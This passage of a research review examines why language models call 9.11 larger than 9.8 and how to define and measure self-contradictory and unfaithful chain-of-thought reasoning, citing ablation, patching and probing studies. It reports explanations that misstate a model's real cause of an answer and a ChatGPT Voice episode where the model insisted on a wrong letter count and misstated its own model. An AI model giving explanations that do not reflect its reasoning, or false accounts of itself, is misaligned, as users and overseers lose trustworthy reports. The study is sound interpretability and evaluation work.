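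The random controls make luck an unlikely explanation. Random controls have varied far more in other experiments. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports results from 0.641 to 1.000 on the study's scale, depending on which random set of attention heads was used in a Qwen model, so a single random set would have proved little. But the random neurons used as controls here may hardly respond to numbers. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that respond just as strongly to these questions but are unrelated to verses or dates.

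The function of the "Bible" neurons is also uncertain. Their labels come from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Choi, Huang and colleagues had a language model describe each of the 458,752 neurons from the texts that activated it most strongly. They scored each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity and correlating the prediction with the real activity. The average correlation was 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions by people, but this accounts for only about 37% of the variation. Choi and colleagues add that a neuron can influence a reply while only moderately active, and the descriptions may not cover such cases.

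Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of patterns in models' hidden states, includes a pattern from the same Llama model that may be related. One automatic method labelled it "legal code and bible verses", and another described it as responding to standalone numbers, such as verse and section citations. If the neurons that Meng and colleagues switched off are similar, they may represent numbered passages more generally. The competing interpretation of 9.11 would then be "item 11 of part 9" in a Bible, a law or a manual.

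Meng and colleagues also suggest that the ablation may have helped by leaving the model with fewer distractions. On this view, the neurons interfere with the comparison without making the model treat 9.11 as a verse. A reader's comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's launch post, describes a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no rs, and it gave the correct count after the reader suppressed neurons related to currency and Indian cities. Because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, the reader may have removed a specific misreading rather than a distraction, but one anecdote is not enough to tell which.

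The researchers also warn of overfitting, where an intervention works on the questions used to develop it but fails on others. This is a serious concern here because X.Y is always both the larger number and the shorter one, so a model that always chose the shorter number would score 100% without comparing any values. The ablation might have improved the comparison or merely made the model favour short numbers. Testing pairs such as 9.1 and 9.12, where the longer number is larger, would distinguish between these explanations. If the score on those pairs fell after the ablation, the ablation would only have replaced one bad rule with another.

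The starting score of 55% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A model that always read the digits after the point as whole numbers would score 0%, so Llama was not doing that consistently. A model that always chose the first number would score 50%, because each pair appears in both orders. Llama did not always choose the first number, since it made no errors on decimals of equal length, but it may have relied on position when the lengths differed. Separate scores for the two orders would show whether it did.

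### The same question in two layouts

Sandoval looked for the cause in the prompt's layout, because the same Llama model answered correctly with a plain layout and incorrectly with one that used "Q:" and "A:". The two prompts are useful for patching because they contain the same numbers but produce opposite answers, so any difference between the runs must come from the layout.

The extra formatting did not cause the error by taking attention away from the numbers. In layer 10, formatting tokens accounted for more of the attention output in the failing layouts (75.6%) than in the working one (59.4%), but setting this share at various levels between 40% and 60% did not affect the error.

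Sandoval then used the logit lens, a method that converts the hidden state at a lower layer into next-token probabilities, as if it came from the top layer. The two runs diverged at layer 25. In the plain layout, "9" became the most likely next token, though Sandoval reports its probability as 22.2% in the text and 58.5% in a figure caption. In the layout with "Q:" and "A:", "9" had a probability of 0.3%, and the most likely token was "both". Sandoval takes layer 25 as the point where the model commits to the correct answer. But "9" is also the first token of 9.11, so its probability shows that the model is about to write one of the two numbers but doesn't show which.

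The patching results are more informative. Copying a layer's whole output from the correct run into the wrong one produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 made the model answer correctly, while the same patch at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying layer 10's attention output from the wrong run into the correct one produced the error. An effect in both directions is good evidence that something in layer 10's attention matters to the answer in this set-up.

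However, the evidence comes from very few cases. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful repairs in 1,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. Those runs used temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, so they amount to a single trial. The interval would be meaningful if each run had used a different question.

Two of the study's five pairs of decimals showed the error, and the repair worked on 9.8 against 9.11 but not on 10.9 against 10.11. Sandoval states that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, gives a success rate of 80%, and counts four successes out of five in an appendix, but the paper's table shows one success out of two. Sandoval suggests that tokenization makes the 10.9 pair different, but Llama 3's tokenizer splits both pairs the same way. A simpler explanation is that the model's answer to the 10.9 question was already "unclear" in the plain layout, so there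 was no clearly correct run to copy from.

It is also uncertain what information the patch carried. Both prompts asked about the same two numbers, so the copied values could have contained the correct comparison or only general information about the plain layout. A control like Quirke's would help distinguish these, using values from a plain prompt about two different numbers, with the larger one in the other position. If the model still answered 9.8, the patch would have changed how it handled the layout. The patch would have carried an answer if the model switched to 9.11, the number in that other position.

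Another weakness is that the prompts were misaligned. Sandoval copied values position by position from the start of each prompt, but one layout starts with "Q:" and the other with "Which", so the values for the "9" in one prompt land on a different token in the other. This may also be why whole-layer patches produced gibberish, which Sandoval attributes to an incompatibility between the two layouts.

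### Do even-numbered heads compare numbers?

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval's paper reports that patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads corrects the error every time. It also reports that patching only seven never works, and that no combination of odd-numbered heads does. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered heads compare numbers and the odd-numbered heads do other things.

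A head's number has no such meaning in the design of the model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads,

output = h₀ + h₁ + … + h₃₁

and a sum is the same in any order. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this fact to match up the heads of separately trained models. Llama-3.1-8B does make groups of four neighbouring heads share some weights, but each group contains two even and two odd heads, so this doesn't separate them either. If 16 of the 32 heads were useful and their numbering were arbitrary, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is 1 in 601,080,390. An error in the code that selected or patched the heads seems much more likely.

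The paper also contradicts itself about how many heads the repair needs. Its introduction states that all 32 are needed and that no subset achieves even partial success, while later sections report success with eight. A figure caption gives each even-numbered head a 100% success rate on its own, but a table lists 0% for single heads.

The explanation for the threshold of eight heads does not work as stated. Sandoval writes that the comparison needs five numerical features, that each even head activates two or three of them, and that only eight heads guarantee all five. Suppose a feature is active whenever at least one of its heads is in the patched group. A group of seven then fails only if it has no head for some feature. Since every group of eight succeeds, at most seven heads can lack any given feature, so each feature can make at most one group of seven fail. Five features could therefore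 explain at most five failures, but the paper reports that all 11,440 groups of seven that can be chosen from the 16 heads fail. Another mechanism, such as a total that must pass a threshold, could produce a sharp limit, but the paper does not demonstrate one.

The reported computing time is also implausibly short. Testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 131,070 in total, would take about 6.55 million runs at 50 runs each. The paper reports four to five hours of computing for the whole project, which would require over 360 runs a second, one prompt at a time. Running each combination only once would still require about seven runs a second.

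No other team appears to have published a replication by December 2026. The nearest comparison is Hindupur and colleagues' account of a different model, in which one head in layer 14 copies the first number and neurons do the comparing. That does not refute a claim about Llama, but it does not support the idea that models in general divide work between even and odd heads. NYU Tandon's own summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, made the result look broader than it is. It reports a "60% accuracy improvement", but in the paper 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced. It also says that the repair does not affect overall performance, which the paper's experiments did not measure.

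### A bias towards "yes" in Gemma

The remaining decimal experiment found a different cause in a different model. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, an online write-up of about 15 hours' work, tested Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT on questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. It used 500 questions of each type.

| Numbers compared | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" |
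|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of equal length | 100% | 5% |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99% | 71% |
| Whole numbers of equal length | 99% | 74% |

Gemma answered "yes" to almost every question about decimals, so it would usually agree that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Neither the extra digit nor a confusion with verses explains this, because Gemma did even worse on decimals of equal length. A test with only false statements such as "9.11 > 9.8" would have made this bias towards "yes" look like a misunderstanding of decimals.

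The correct answer could still be read from the model's hidden states. The author measured how far each layer's hidden state leaned toward the output "Yes" or "No". Near the top of the model, this gave the right answer for 80% to 90% of questions, but at the last layer accuracy on decimals fell close to chance. Skipping the last layer, by using the output of the layer below instead, improved the answers. So did switching off about 50 of the last layer's 9,216 neurons. The author got similar results when choosing the neurons on one part of the data and testing the effect of switching them off on another.

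The ablation may have corrected a bias toward "yes" without improving how Gemma compares numbers. Nearly all of Gemma's mistakes on numbers were wrong "yes" answers, so the neurons that contributed most to them were bound to push toward "yes". Subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "Yes" might work just as well, and would be a useful control.

### Could training text teach a rival rule?

The rival reading of 9.11 suggested by the Transluce result could come from the version numbers, section numbers, dates and verses in training text. In all of these, 9.11 correctly comes after 9.8, but the same ordering rule gives the wrong answer for decimals. A model could learn this rule alongside the decimal rule and sometimes apply it in the wrong place.

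In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied whether consistency makes a wrong rule easier to learn. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version of the text and coherent in the other, meaning that the incorrect solutions to every problem of a given type contained the same systematic mistake. Nothing in a problem indicated which solution was correct.

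The measure was the share of probability that the trained model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(false) over all possible false solutions)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The score has to sum over all the false solutions because an error can take many forms. If it can take ten, such a model would give 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each false one. The correct solution would then be ten times as likely as any single false one, even though the model had no preference for correct mathematics. The revised paper withdraws several claims from its first version because they depended on such one-to-one comparisons.

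With random errors, the largest of the main models, at 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%. With coherent errors the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, so the model had no preference for the correct rule. When it wrote its own solutions to new problems, it solved 35.5% with coherent errors and 52.8% with random ones. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when coherent errors made up 60% of the text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%.

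In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, a digit in the problem determined which false solution appeared in the text, so the model could learn to predict the error. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 54% to 57% for random errors. Krestnikov cannot tell whether the models moved toward the false solutions or just became less confident, and the correct solution remained more probable than the particular false one in the text. Unlike with the other coherent rules, the models favoured the correct solution over the one that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem.

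These results make the rival-rule hypothesis for 9.11 more plausible, because a consistent ordering of version or verse numbers is the kind of pattern that these models did not filter out. But Krestnikov did not test decimals and makes no claims about commercial models. Unlike the text in Krestnikov's experiments, real text also usually contains a cue to which ordering applies, such as the word "version" or "chapter", and a model can learn to use it. The rival rule should cause trouble mainly when a question lacks such cues, as "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" does. Small changes in layout might then be enough to favour one rule or the other. This would fit Sandoval's results, but nobody has shown that it happens.

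One of Sandoval's other pairs fits this explanation less well. The numbers 8.7 and 8.12 could be verses or dates just as easily as 9.8 and 9.11, yet Llama ranked them correctly in the layout where it got 9.8 and 9.11 wrong. Perhaps 9.11 has unusually strong associations, or perhaps the rival rule is not the cause. A direct test would be to train two small models on text that differs only in whether it includes version numbers, section numbers, dates and verses, and then compare their errors on decimals. An experimenter could also test an existing model on pairs such as 9.8 and 9.7431, where one number has an ending that no verse or date would have. If the rival readings cause the error, it should be rarer on those pairs.

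### From small models to large ones

Experimenters turned wrong answers into right ones in both Llama and Gemma without further training. This implies that the models already had much of what they needed to answer correctly, as Yuchi and colleagues' probes also suggest, and that other parts of the computation interfered. Llama's answers changed after interventions on number-related associations and on attention in a middle layer, while Gemma's improved when its last layer had less influence. The two models may therefore be making the same mistake for different reasons.

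Research on other comparisons has also used small models. Hindupur and colleagues used one with 7 billion parameters. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that changing hidden states near the end of the second quantity could steer how Qwen3-4B-Base compared lengths written with units. Both studies found that the model combined the two quantities at the position of the second one, but neither examined decimals that share a whole-number part.

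The largest model in the decimal studies is Llama-3.1-70B. Sandoval reports an error rate of 60% before instruction tuning and 70% after it, but these figures come from only ten runs of one question, and the paper reports no patching of this model. Outsiders with enough hardware could run the same interventions on large open-weight models, but only the developer can run them on closed models such as GPT-4o. The causal evidence for the Bible-verse explanation comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, although the explanation is often given for why chatbots in general got 9.11 wrong.

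## What counts as a contradiction in a model's reasoning?

A model's output contradicts itself when it contains two statements that cannot both be true, or when its steps support a different final answer from the one given. The contradiction is unresolved if it is not acknowledged or corrected later in the same output. A reader can spot a wrong comparison, such as 9.11 being larger than 9.8, from the answer alone, but has to compare different parts of the output to find a contradiction.

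Here are six invented cases, all in answer to the question "Which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.8?"

| Case | Example | Self-contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps conflict | "9.8 is 9.80, so it is larger than 9.11. But 9.11 has more digits, so it is larger than 9.8." | Yes |
| The steps conflict with the final answer | "9.8 is 9.80, and 80 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths. Answer: 9.11." | Yes |
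| Separate replies conflict | The model answers 9.8 on one try and 9.11 on the next. | No, because each reply may be consistent |
| The argument is false but consistent | "11 is more than 8, so 9.11 is larger. Answer: 9.11." | No |
| The reasoning is unfaithful | "9.8 is 9.80, which is more than 9.11. Answer: 9.8." In fact the model chose 9.8 because it came second in the question. | No, but the explanation misstates the cause |
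| The model corrects itself openly | "11 is more than 8, so 9.11 is larger. Wait, that's wrong, because 9.8 is 9.80. Answer: 9.8." | Yes, but the model resolves it |

### Steps that don't match the answer

A model can get every step right and still give the wrong answer. *TrAC* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up algebra problem in which a model works out that x − 2 = 8 and so x = 10, but then answers 8. To find out which answer the steps support, the method adds "The final answer is" after them and lets the model complete the sentence. If the model writes 10, its original answer did not match the reasoning.

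Real models do this too. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models under pressure to abandon correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chain of thought was still correct in 32% of the cases where the answer first changed, the lowest share among the study's datasets.

Some mismatches are harder to classify. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna a detective puzzle with four suspects. The model's reasoning described Justin Tanner, the actual murderer, as a likely suspect, but its final answer was Ed Puckett. A likely suspect may still be innocent, so the reasoning doesn't support the answer but doesn't strictly contradict it either. The same applies to a reply that calls 9.8 "probably" larger and then answers 9.11. The printed reasoning also looks like a condensed summary, so the full version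 may have contained a step that led to Puckett.

A reply can also fail to settle on one answer. *Beg to Differ* (2025) has one label for reasoning that contains conflicting facts and another for reasoning that ends with several answers and no clear preference. A reply that concluded with both 9.8 and 9.11 would get the second label, and it would also contradict itself if the question allowed only one answer.

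### Open corrections and unfaithful reasoning

Salimi and colleagues count a step as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. If the model explicitly recognizes its mistake and changes direction, they count that as backtracking. Considering an answer and rejecting it is neither, because the model never claimed the answer was right. Llama 4 Scout did this when it wrote that 9.11 seems larger at first glance and then explained why it isn't.

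A correction resolves a contradiction only if the rest of the response is consistent with it. If the last example in the table ended with "Answer: 9.11", the final answer would repeat the original mistake and contradict the corrected steps.

Some evaluators treat an open self-correction as a different fault from contradiction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested how models answer questions about images. If the reply shown to the user contains something like "wait, let me reconsider", they classify it as leaked reasoning, because the user should see a finished answer. They do not also count the corrected mistake as a contradiction.

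Unfaithful reasoning is harder to find because the text alone may show nothing wrong. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B chose the answer in the same position as the correct answer in the solved example. If it had then explained its choice by comparing tenths, the explanation would have been unfaithful even if every sentence in it was true.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for this by tracking how probable the model's answer was after each step. On one mathematics problem, the probability passed 80% at step 2 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the answer did not appear in the model's reasoning until step 6. The probability alone does not show whether the steps in between justified an answer that was already settled or were a real check that could have changed it.

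### When 9.11 changes from a decimal to a version number

The definitions are harder to apply when a number changes its meaning partway through a reply. Consider another invented answer:

> 9.8 is the same as 9.80, so it is larger than 9.11. But 11 comes after 8, so 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The larger number is 9.11.

The first sentence is true of decimals, and the second would be true of software versions if "larger" meant "later". A generous reader could therefore argue that they are about different things and do not conflict.

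Under a strict test from Wang and colleagues, two claims form a hard contradiction if they are about the same thing, at the same time, under the same conditions and measuring convention, and they cannot both be true. The reply must also assert both claims, without retracting either or offering it only as an alternative.

Two statements must share a convention to contradict each other. Under the instructions, though, the judge can excuse a switch to version numbers only if the reply distinguishes the two conventions, and must rely on the text to decide. This reply never mentions versions, and the question asked about numbers, so the reply contains a contradiction. Without that rule, a reader could excuse almost any contradiction by imagining a second meaning for one of its terms.

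Mentioning versions would not always remove the contradiction. Suppose the second sentence read "But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8." The two steps would be compatible, but the final answer would still name 9.11 as the larger *number*, which conflicts with the first step. If the reply instead ended with "So 9.11 is the later version", it would be consistent but would not answer the question.

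### An early measurement

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, used a broader definition. They revised the paper in 2024, and the later version includes Claude 3 Opus. Let rᵢ be 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let a be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call a reply self-contradictory if it meets any one of these conditions:

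- **Type 1, correct reasoning with a wrong answer:** rᵢ = 1 for every step, and a = 0.
- **Type 2, wrong reasoning with a right answer:** rᵢ = 0 for at least one step, and a = 1.
- **Type 3, conflicting steps:** rᵢ contradicts rⱼ for some i ≠ j.

The questions came from three datasets, WinoBias, WinoGender and WinoGrande. Each question asks which person or thing a pronoun or blank in a short sentence refers to. The first two datasets test whether social stereotypes influence the answer, and WinoGrande tests the use of context. Liu and colleagues chose these datasets because people find the questions very easy.

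A model's reasoning steps clearly conflicted when it interpreted the WinoBias sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." The model correctly wrote that the farmer had brought the dirt, but then inferred that "she" was the cleaner because the cleaner was the one who got mad.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus on 50 questions from each dataset, at temperature 0. They asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning, and gave either six solved examples or none. People labelled the resulting 1,800 replies. The table shows the share of self-contradictory replies when the answer came first, with accuracy in brackets.

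| Model | Solved examples | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 28% (56%) | 60% (86%) | 30% (74%) |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 32% (72%) | 26% (96%) | 18% (78%) |
| Mistral 7B | None | 48% (44%) | 42% (82%) | 24% (72%) |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 50% (36%) | 26% (84%) | 26% (74%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 10% (78%) | 12% (86%) | 6% (94%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 10% (86%) | 2% (100%) | 4% (100%) |

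These rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 questions. On WinoBias without examples, GPT-3.5's 28% is 14 replies (95% confidence interval about 17% to 42%), and Claude's 10% is five replies (about 4% to 21%).

More accurate models tended to contradict themselves less. Across the models and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and the contradiction rate was −0.634, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The correlation was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 or Mistral alone. Liu and colleagues take this as a reason not to judge reasoning by accuracy alone. That advice is sensible, but the table's six results per model are too few to show that accuracy and contradiction are unrelated.

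### Does wrong reasoning with a right answer contradict itself?

The main problem with this definition is that wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer without any contradiction. Suppose a model follows the rule that the decimal with fewer digits is always larger. The rule correctly picks 9.8 over 9.11, so the reply counts as self-contradictory under Liu and colleagues' definition. The same rule wrongly picks 9.1 over 9.12, and that reply doesn't count as self-contradictory, even though the reasoning is equally consistent in both cases.

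Liu and colleagues' formula also counts a reply as self-contradictory if it openly corrects a mistake. A reply that first claims 9.11 is larger, then corrects itself and answers 9.8, contains a wrong step and a right answer. Even a single wrong step that the answer doesn't depend on would make a correct solution self-contradictory, and such steps can be common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the final answer did not depend on about 89% of the wrong steps, though the share was low for some other models on the same problems.

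In the study, the most common flaw in this category was "begging the question", where the reasoning assumes its conclusion. In one example, an analyst walked to a cashier because "she" needed to make a deposit. The model reasoned that the analyst needed to make the deposit, so "she" was the analyst. The argument may be circular, but its statements are true and consistent with each other.

To see how much this category matters, take the study's larger sample of WinoBias sentences, in which the models saw six solved examples and answered before reasoning. It contains 353 sentences that fit US stereotypes and 353 that go against them. Two of the authors labelled the replies. They agreed closely on a shared set of 200, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and then each labelled part of the rest. The shares they report for each type give approximately these rates:

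| Model and sentences | All three types | Without wrong reasoning that led to a right answer | Conflicting steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, against stereotype | 37% | 9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, fitting stereotype | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, against stereotype | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, fitting stereotype | 32% | 3% | 0.3% |

Wrong reasoning with a right answer makes up about 72% of GPT-3.5's contradictions on sentences that go against stereotypes and 97% on sentences that fit them. By the full definition, GPT-3.5 contradicts itself more often on sentences that fit stereotypes, but if this category is excluded, it does so less often. The paper also reports shares for WinoGrande, but they are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error.

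Even the reduced rates are probably too high, because correct reasoning with a wrong answer isn't always a contradiction either. The researchers count reasoning as correct if it contains no false information or fallacy, even when it leaves out evidence. In one example, the model considered only that a carpenter had hired an assistant and concluded that "he" was the carpenter. The answer was wrong, but it matched the reasoning. However, the column for conflicting steps may miss some cases. When two steps conflict, at least one is wrong, so a reply with conflicting steps and a right answer fits two of the categories.

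The same problem affects a surprising result for Claude 3 Opus. When it had to reason before answering, without examples, its contradiction rate on WinoBias was 64%, compared with 10% when it answered first. Yet 90% of its answers were right, so at most five of the 32 replies counted as self-contradictory had a wrong answer. Most of the 32 may therefore have contained flawed reasoning but no contradiction.

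In words, Liu and colleagues define self-contradictory reasoning more loosely, as reasoning that does not support the answer. Their rates are a useful measure of how often this happens. A user who relies on an explanation has good reason to care whether it supports the answer, even if no part of it contradicts another.

### Could GPT-4 find the contradictions?

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to find the self-contradictory replies. They scored it with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged replies that really are contradictory, with recall R, the share of contradictory replies that the detector flags:

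F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best of three methods overall had GPT-4 check each reply for specific flaws, such as begging the question. A formula then combined GPT-4's findings with whether the final answer was right, so the method needed an answer key. On GPT-3.5's replies to the sentences that go against stereotypes, this method reached an F1 of 52.2%, compared with 25.3% for asking GPT-4 whether a reply was self-contradictory. Four computer science students, who each labelled 150 samples from the same test set, averaged 66.7%.

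GPT-4's F1 was slightly lower than that of a program that flagged every reply as self-contradictory. Of the 353 replies in the set, 129 were self-contradictory, so such a program would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 36.5% and an F1 of 53.5%.

The students' score is also a reason to doubt the definition. They worked from written instructions and six examples of each flaw, but they disagreed with the two authors' labels far more than the authors disagreed with each other. The categories may be hard to apply for anyone who did not help devise them.

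Using a narrower definition, Wang and colleagues found much lower rates for recent models. On 2,415 image questions chosen to provoke faulty replies, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 0.75% of replies with its reasoning mode off and 0.14% with it on. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Liu and colleagues' rates. Wang and colleagues also exclude contradictions within leaked reasoning, which lowers their count.

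### How many e's are in "seventeen"?

A clip from September 2026 shows a contradiction that readers can recognize without understanding decimals. A content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), it answered three, spelled the word correctly with all four e's, and then repeated that the answer was three. It kept to that answer when Husk objected. At one point it replied "Alright", but when he asked whether it agreed, it said the answer was still three.

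The spelling is a correct step that supports an answer of four, so it contradicts the final answer. The contradiction is unresolved because the model never acknowledged it. "Alright" does not count as a correction because the model did not withdraw its claim.

The chatbot told Husk it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest generation of models. An OpenAI employee replied to the clip, saying Voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1. That model can pass difficult questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. Husk asked why it would not pass the question on when a user challenged its answer, and the employee called this a "good point". The clip is evidence about GPT-Live-1 and how ChatGPT chooses between models, but not about GPT-6.

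Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 the same question when OpenAI released it on 8 July. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that it answered "two". The July and September answers conflict, but they are separate replies. Only the September conversation shows a self-contradiction, because the model spelled out the word and then miscounted its letters.

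## Why can a written chain of thought contradict itself?

A chain of thought can contradict itself because a model writes it one token at a time and cannot go back to change earlier tokens. Whether it does depends partly on when the model settles on an answer, and on whether the same computation produces both the answer and the steps.

### Writing one token at a time

If x is the question and y is a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability that the model writes this reply is

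p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token at a time using these probabilities, and in ordinary use nothing checks the finished reply for consistency. The reply is consistent only if the model has learned to make later tokens agree with earlier ones.

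Suppose that whenever a model has to name the larger number, it picks 9.11 in 60% of cases and 9.8 in 40% (these percentages are invented). If it names the number at the start of a reply and again at the end, and the two choices are independent, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of its replies will contradict themselves. A model that always repeats its first choice will never contradict itself this way, but its answers will be wrong just as often.

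Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn against blaming errors on word-by-word generation itself. People also produce words one at a time, and any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as the product above, including one that gives every contradictory text probability zero. So the fault must lie in the probabilities the model has learned. But Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave computation aside, and it matters here because a model that opens with the answer has to finish the comparison before it writes any working.

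*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a similar problem with addition. Models write a sum from left to right, but carries move from right to left, and the models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, one short of a carry, so a model that looks no further will start with 3. If it then works through the columns from the right, it will get 402 and contradict its first answer.

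The same thing can happen in a reply that opens by naming 9.11 and then does the working correctly:

1. The model writes "9" and ".", then has to choose between "11" and "8". It chooses "11".
2. It announces a check and rewrites 9.8 as 9.80.
3. It writes "9.80 > 9.11", which contradicts the opening. The model could now recover by writing that its first statement was wrong.
4. It starts a concluding sentence instead and has to choose between "11" and "8" again. Choosing "8" would give the right final answer, while choosing "11" would repeat the opening.

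At steps 3 and 4, the next token's probabilities depend on text that includes the false opening. The model's training data probably also includes many texts that open with a claim, check it and end by confirming it, because people usually fix a wrong opening before they publish. This pattern may make "11" a likely ending even after a correct calculation.

### Settling on an answer early

Asking a model to reason first keeps it from opening with a wrong answer, but it may still settle on an answer long before it finishes reasoning. Researchers test for this with forced answering. They cut the reasoning off after a sentence, add the end-of-reasoning marker, and make the model answer immediately. Repeating this after every sentence shows when the answer last changed.

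Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. The forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average. The 32% is an average over very different tasks, including tool selection, where the model almost never changed its choice. On multiple-choice questions, about half the answers never changed.

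How closely the written reasoning tracks a model's internal answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from part of their reasoning: forced answering, which makes the model answer early; a probe on its hidden states; and another language model that read only the text. On the fairly easy knowledge questions in MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the model reading the text could not identify the answer until later. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

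Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Comparing two decimals is probably closer to the easy questions, so a model could settle on 9.11 before writing its first step.

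Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often commit to an answer suddenly. They studied three open reasoning models and kept only cases where the reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence in an answer that it couldn't give correctly without reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, the most influential sentence typically raised the model's confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most influential one. The point of commitment came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in Google's Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. The models often kept writing doubts and checks after it, but these rarely changed the answer. A check that shows 9.8 is larger may therefore come too late to change an answer of 9.11.

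A probe that appears to show a model committing early to an answer may only be detecting what the model will write next. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles in which the reasoning mentions several candidate answers. They read Qwen3.5-4B's hidden state just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while a similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Likewise, if a probe can read "11" from a hidden state, the model may only be about to mention 9.11.

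Han and colleagues also found that a probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate when Qwen3-8B answered knowledge questions in its reasoning mode. The model, task and probe all differed from the earlier experiment, so they could not tell which change reversed the result. Forced answering avoids the confusion with upcoming words because the model has to give an answer, but it interrupts the model when it would normally have kept reasoning.

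### Mistakes that exist before the first written step

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of a model's mistakes by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch, which gave them full control over its training. They used computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem described quantities that depended on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and asked for one of them. The training solutions computed only the quantities needed for the answer. After training, the model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind.

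A probe on the model's hidden states could predict which quantities the model needed before it wrote the first step. To provoke mistakes, Ye and colleagues changed which quantity a problem asked for, which made the model compute some quantities it didn't need. On the harder problems, with the question at the end, the probe classified about 90% to 92% of all quantities correctly. But for the unneeded quantities that the model later computed, the probe was right only 17% to 24% of the time. In the other cases, it had classified the quantity as needed before the model wrote anything.

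These solutions were correct despite their extra steps, so the result does not show that a probe can predict a wrong answer before the first step. Ye and colleagues studied wrong solutions separately, using probes at the start of each sentence. These probes often marked a quantity as needed and ready to compute when it wasn't. At the first faulty quantity in a wrong solution, they were right only 40% to 61% of the time, compared with about 98% or more over all quantities.

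Both results suggest that many mistakes come from the model's internal computation rather than an unlucky random choice of token. They do not show how often a probe raises a false alarm, because the figures cover only cases where the model made a mistake. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o also computed unneeded quantities, but they could not probe those models.

### Reasoning written to fit the answer

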